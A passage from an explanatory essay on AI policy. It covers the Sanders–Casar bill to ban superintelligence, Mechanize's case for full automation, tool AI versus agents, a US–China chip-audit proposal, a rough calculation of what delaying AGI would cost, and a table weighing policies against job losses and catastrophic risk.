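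On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors base their case on the summer's break-ins and the danger of new biological weapons, not on job losses.

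The ban could still protect many jobs because it defines superintelligence broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any AI system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is close to the usual meaning of human-level AI. The press release uses a narrower description, systems that "surpass human intelligence". Under the broader definition, a court might have to decide whether some models already on sale were illegal. Narrow programs such as medical billing software would remain legal under either definition and could go on displacing workers.

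Common Dreams reports that in November Sanders urged the new Democratic majority in Congress to pass both the data-centre moratorium and the ban.

### The case for full automation

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize in 2025 to help AI replace workers across the whole economy, partly by building simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do office jobs. They expect full automation to bring enormous economic growth and much higher living standards.

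"The future of AI is already written" argues that people have no real choice between AI tools and agents that automate entire jobs, because agents will be so much more useful that somebody will build them. On this view, people can only decide whether to hurry the process along or leave it to others. The essay cites inventions that several people made independently at around the same time, as evidence that technology follows a course nobody controls.

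That history is a good reason to doubt that one company could prevent AGI by refusing to build it. It is weaker evidence about what governments could do together. Two inventors could each build a telephone in a workshop, but the most capable AI models need huge numbers of chips from a small group of suppliers. People have also largely refrained from cloning humans, as Carlsmith notes. Mechanize's hopes for full automation depend on people sharing the gains and on the agents doing what people want, and the other side worries about both.

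Others make the more practical objection that tools tend to become agents. A programmer can turn a chatbot into a simple agent with a short program that lets it run commands and feeds the results back to it. Customers have a reason to want this, because an assistant that deals with the whole inbox saves more time than one that drafts emails for approval. A rule that applied only to training would fail, because people could turn a tool into an agent afterwards.

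Aguirre's liability rule would give established companies a reason not to make that change, and limits on running models would restrict how many agents they could run. Neither would do much to stop a criminal from running a stolen model on a few rented servers. The proposal is therefore better at preventing the largest systems than at keeping every AI system a tool.

Countries might also refuse to limit themselves unless their rivals do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes an agreement under which American and Chinese auditors would inspect each other's data centres and follow new chips from the factory. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in places it could audit, and China could be similarly confident about American chips. A country with 10 million chips could hide at most 150,000. A dangerous training run that needed a million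 chips for three months would take about 20 months on the hidden ones. That would give the other side time to respond, but neither country has signed such an agreement.

### The cost of delay

Supporters of superintelligence argue that it could cure diseases, address climate change and make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. If they are right, a ban would delay treatments, and people would die waiting for them.

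One reply is that most of these gains don't require AGI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point in his endorsement of Aguirre's essay on the Keep the Future Human website. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* similarly argues that "scientist AI", which would assist research without acting as an agent, could provide the scientific benefits without the existential risks. Rodriguez adds that existing models could still transform science and medicine, and that people could keep using them during a slowdown. Aguirre concedes in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* that some of the gains would take longer.

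How much longer depends on the field. A mathematician who has to direct her AI at every step might be far slower than an agent working alone. New drugs still have to go through human trials, so designing them faster would remove only part of the wait.

The delay can be weighed against the risk with some invented numbers. Suppose AGI would save a million more lives a year than tools would, and a policy delayed it by five years. The delay would cost 5 million lives. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the policy would save as many as it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by:

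5 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.06 percentage points

If AGI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million annual deaths, a five-year delay would result in 300 million deaths that AGI could have prevented, and the policy would have to lower the risk by 3.75 percentage points to make up for them. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original 5% estimate could still support the delay, but only if it removed three-quarters of the risk. It wouldn't do that unless researchers used the time to make AI safer.

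### Effects on each concern

| Policy | Job displacement | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Income support | Replaces lost wages, but not status or bargaining power | Little effect, though it may prevent some unrest |
| Retraining | Helps while there are jobs that AI can't do as cheaply | Little effect |
| Tax on automation | Slows it while AI costs almost as much as workers | Slightly weakens the incentive to build agents |
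| Alignment research | May speed it up | Reduces the risk of a misaligned takeover, but not of misuse by an AI system's operators |
| Security and safety testing | Delays it briefly at most | Reduces theft and misuse, and catches some faults |
| AI that complements workers | Protects wages and bargaining power | Depends on how autonomous the AI is |
| Tool AI, with limits on computing power and strict liability | Prevents wholesale replacement, but not all job losses | Reduces the risk of losing control, but people can still misuse tools |
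| Sanders and Casar's ban | Prevents displacement by human-level AI, but not by narrow software | Reduces the risk if the ban is enforceable and other countries join |
| Data-centre moratorium | Slows it until workers share in the gains | Slows the growth of AI until safeguards are in place |
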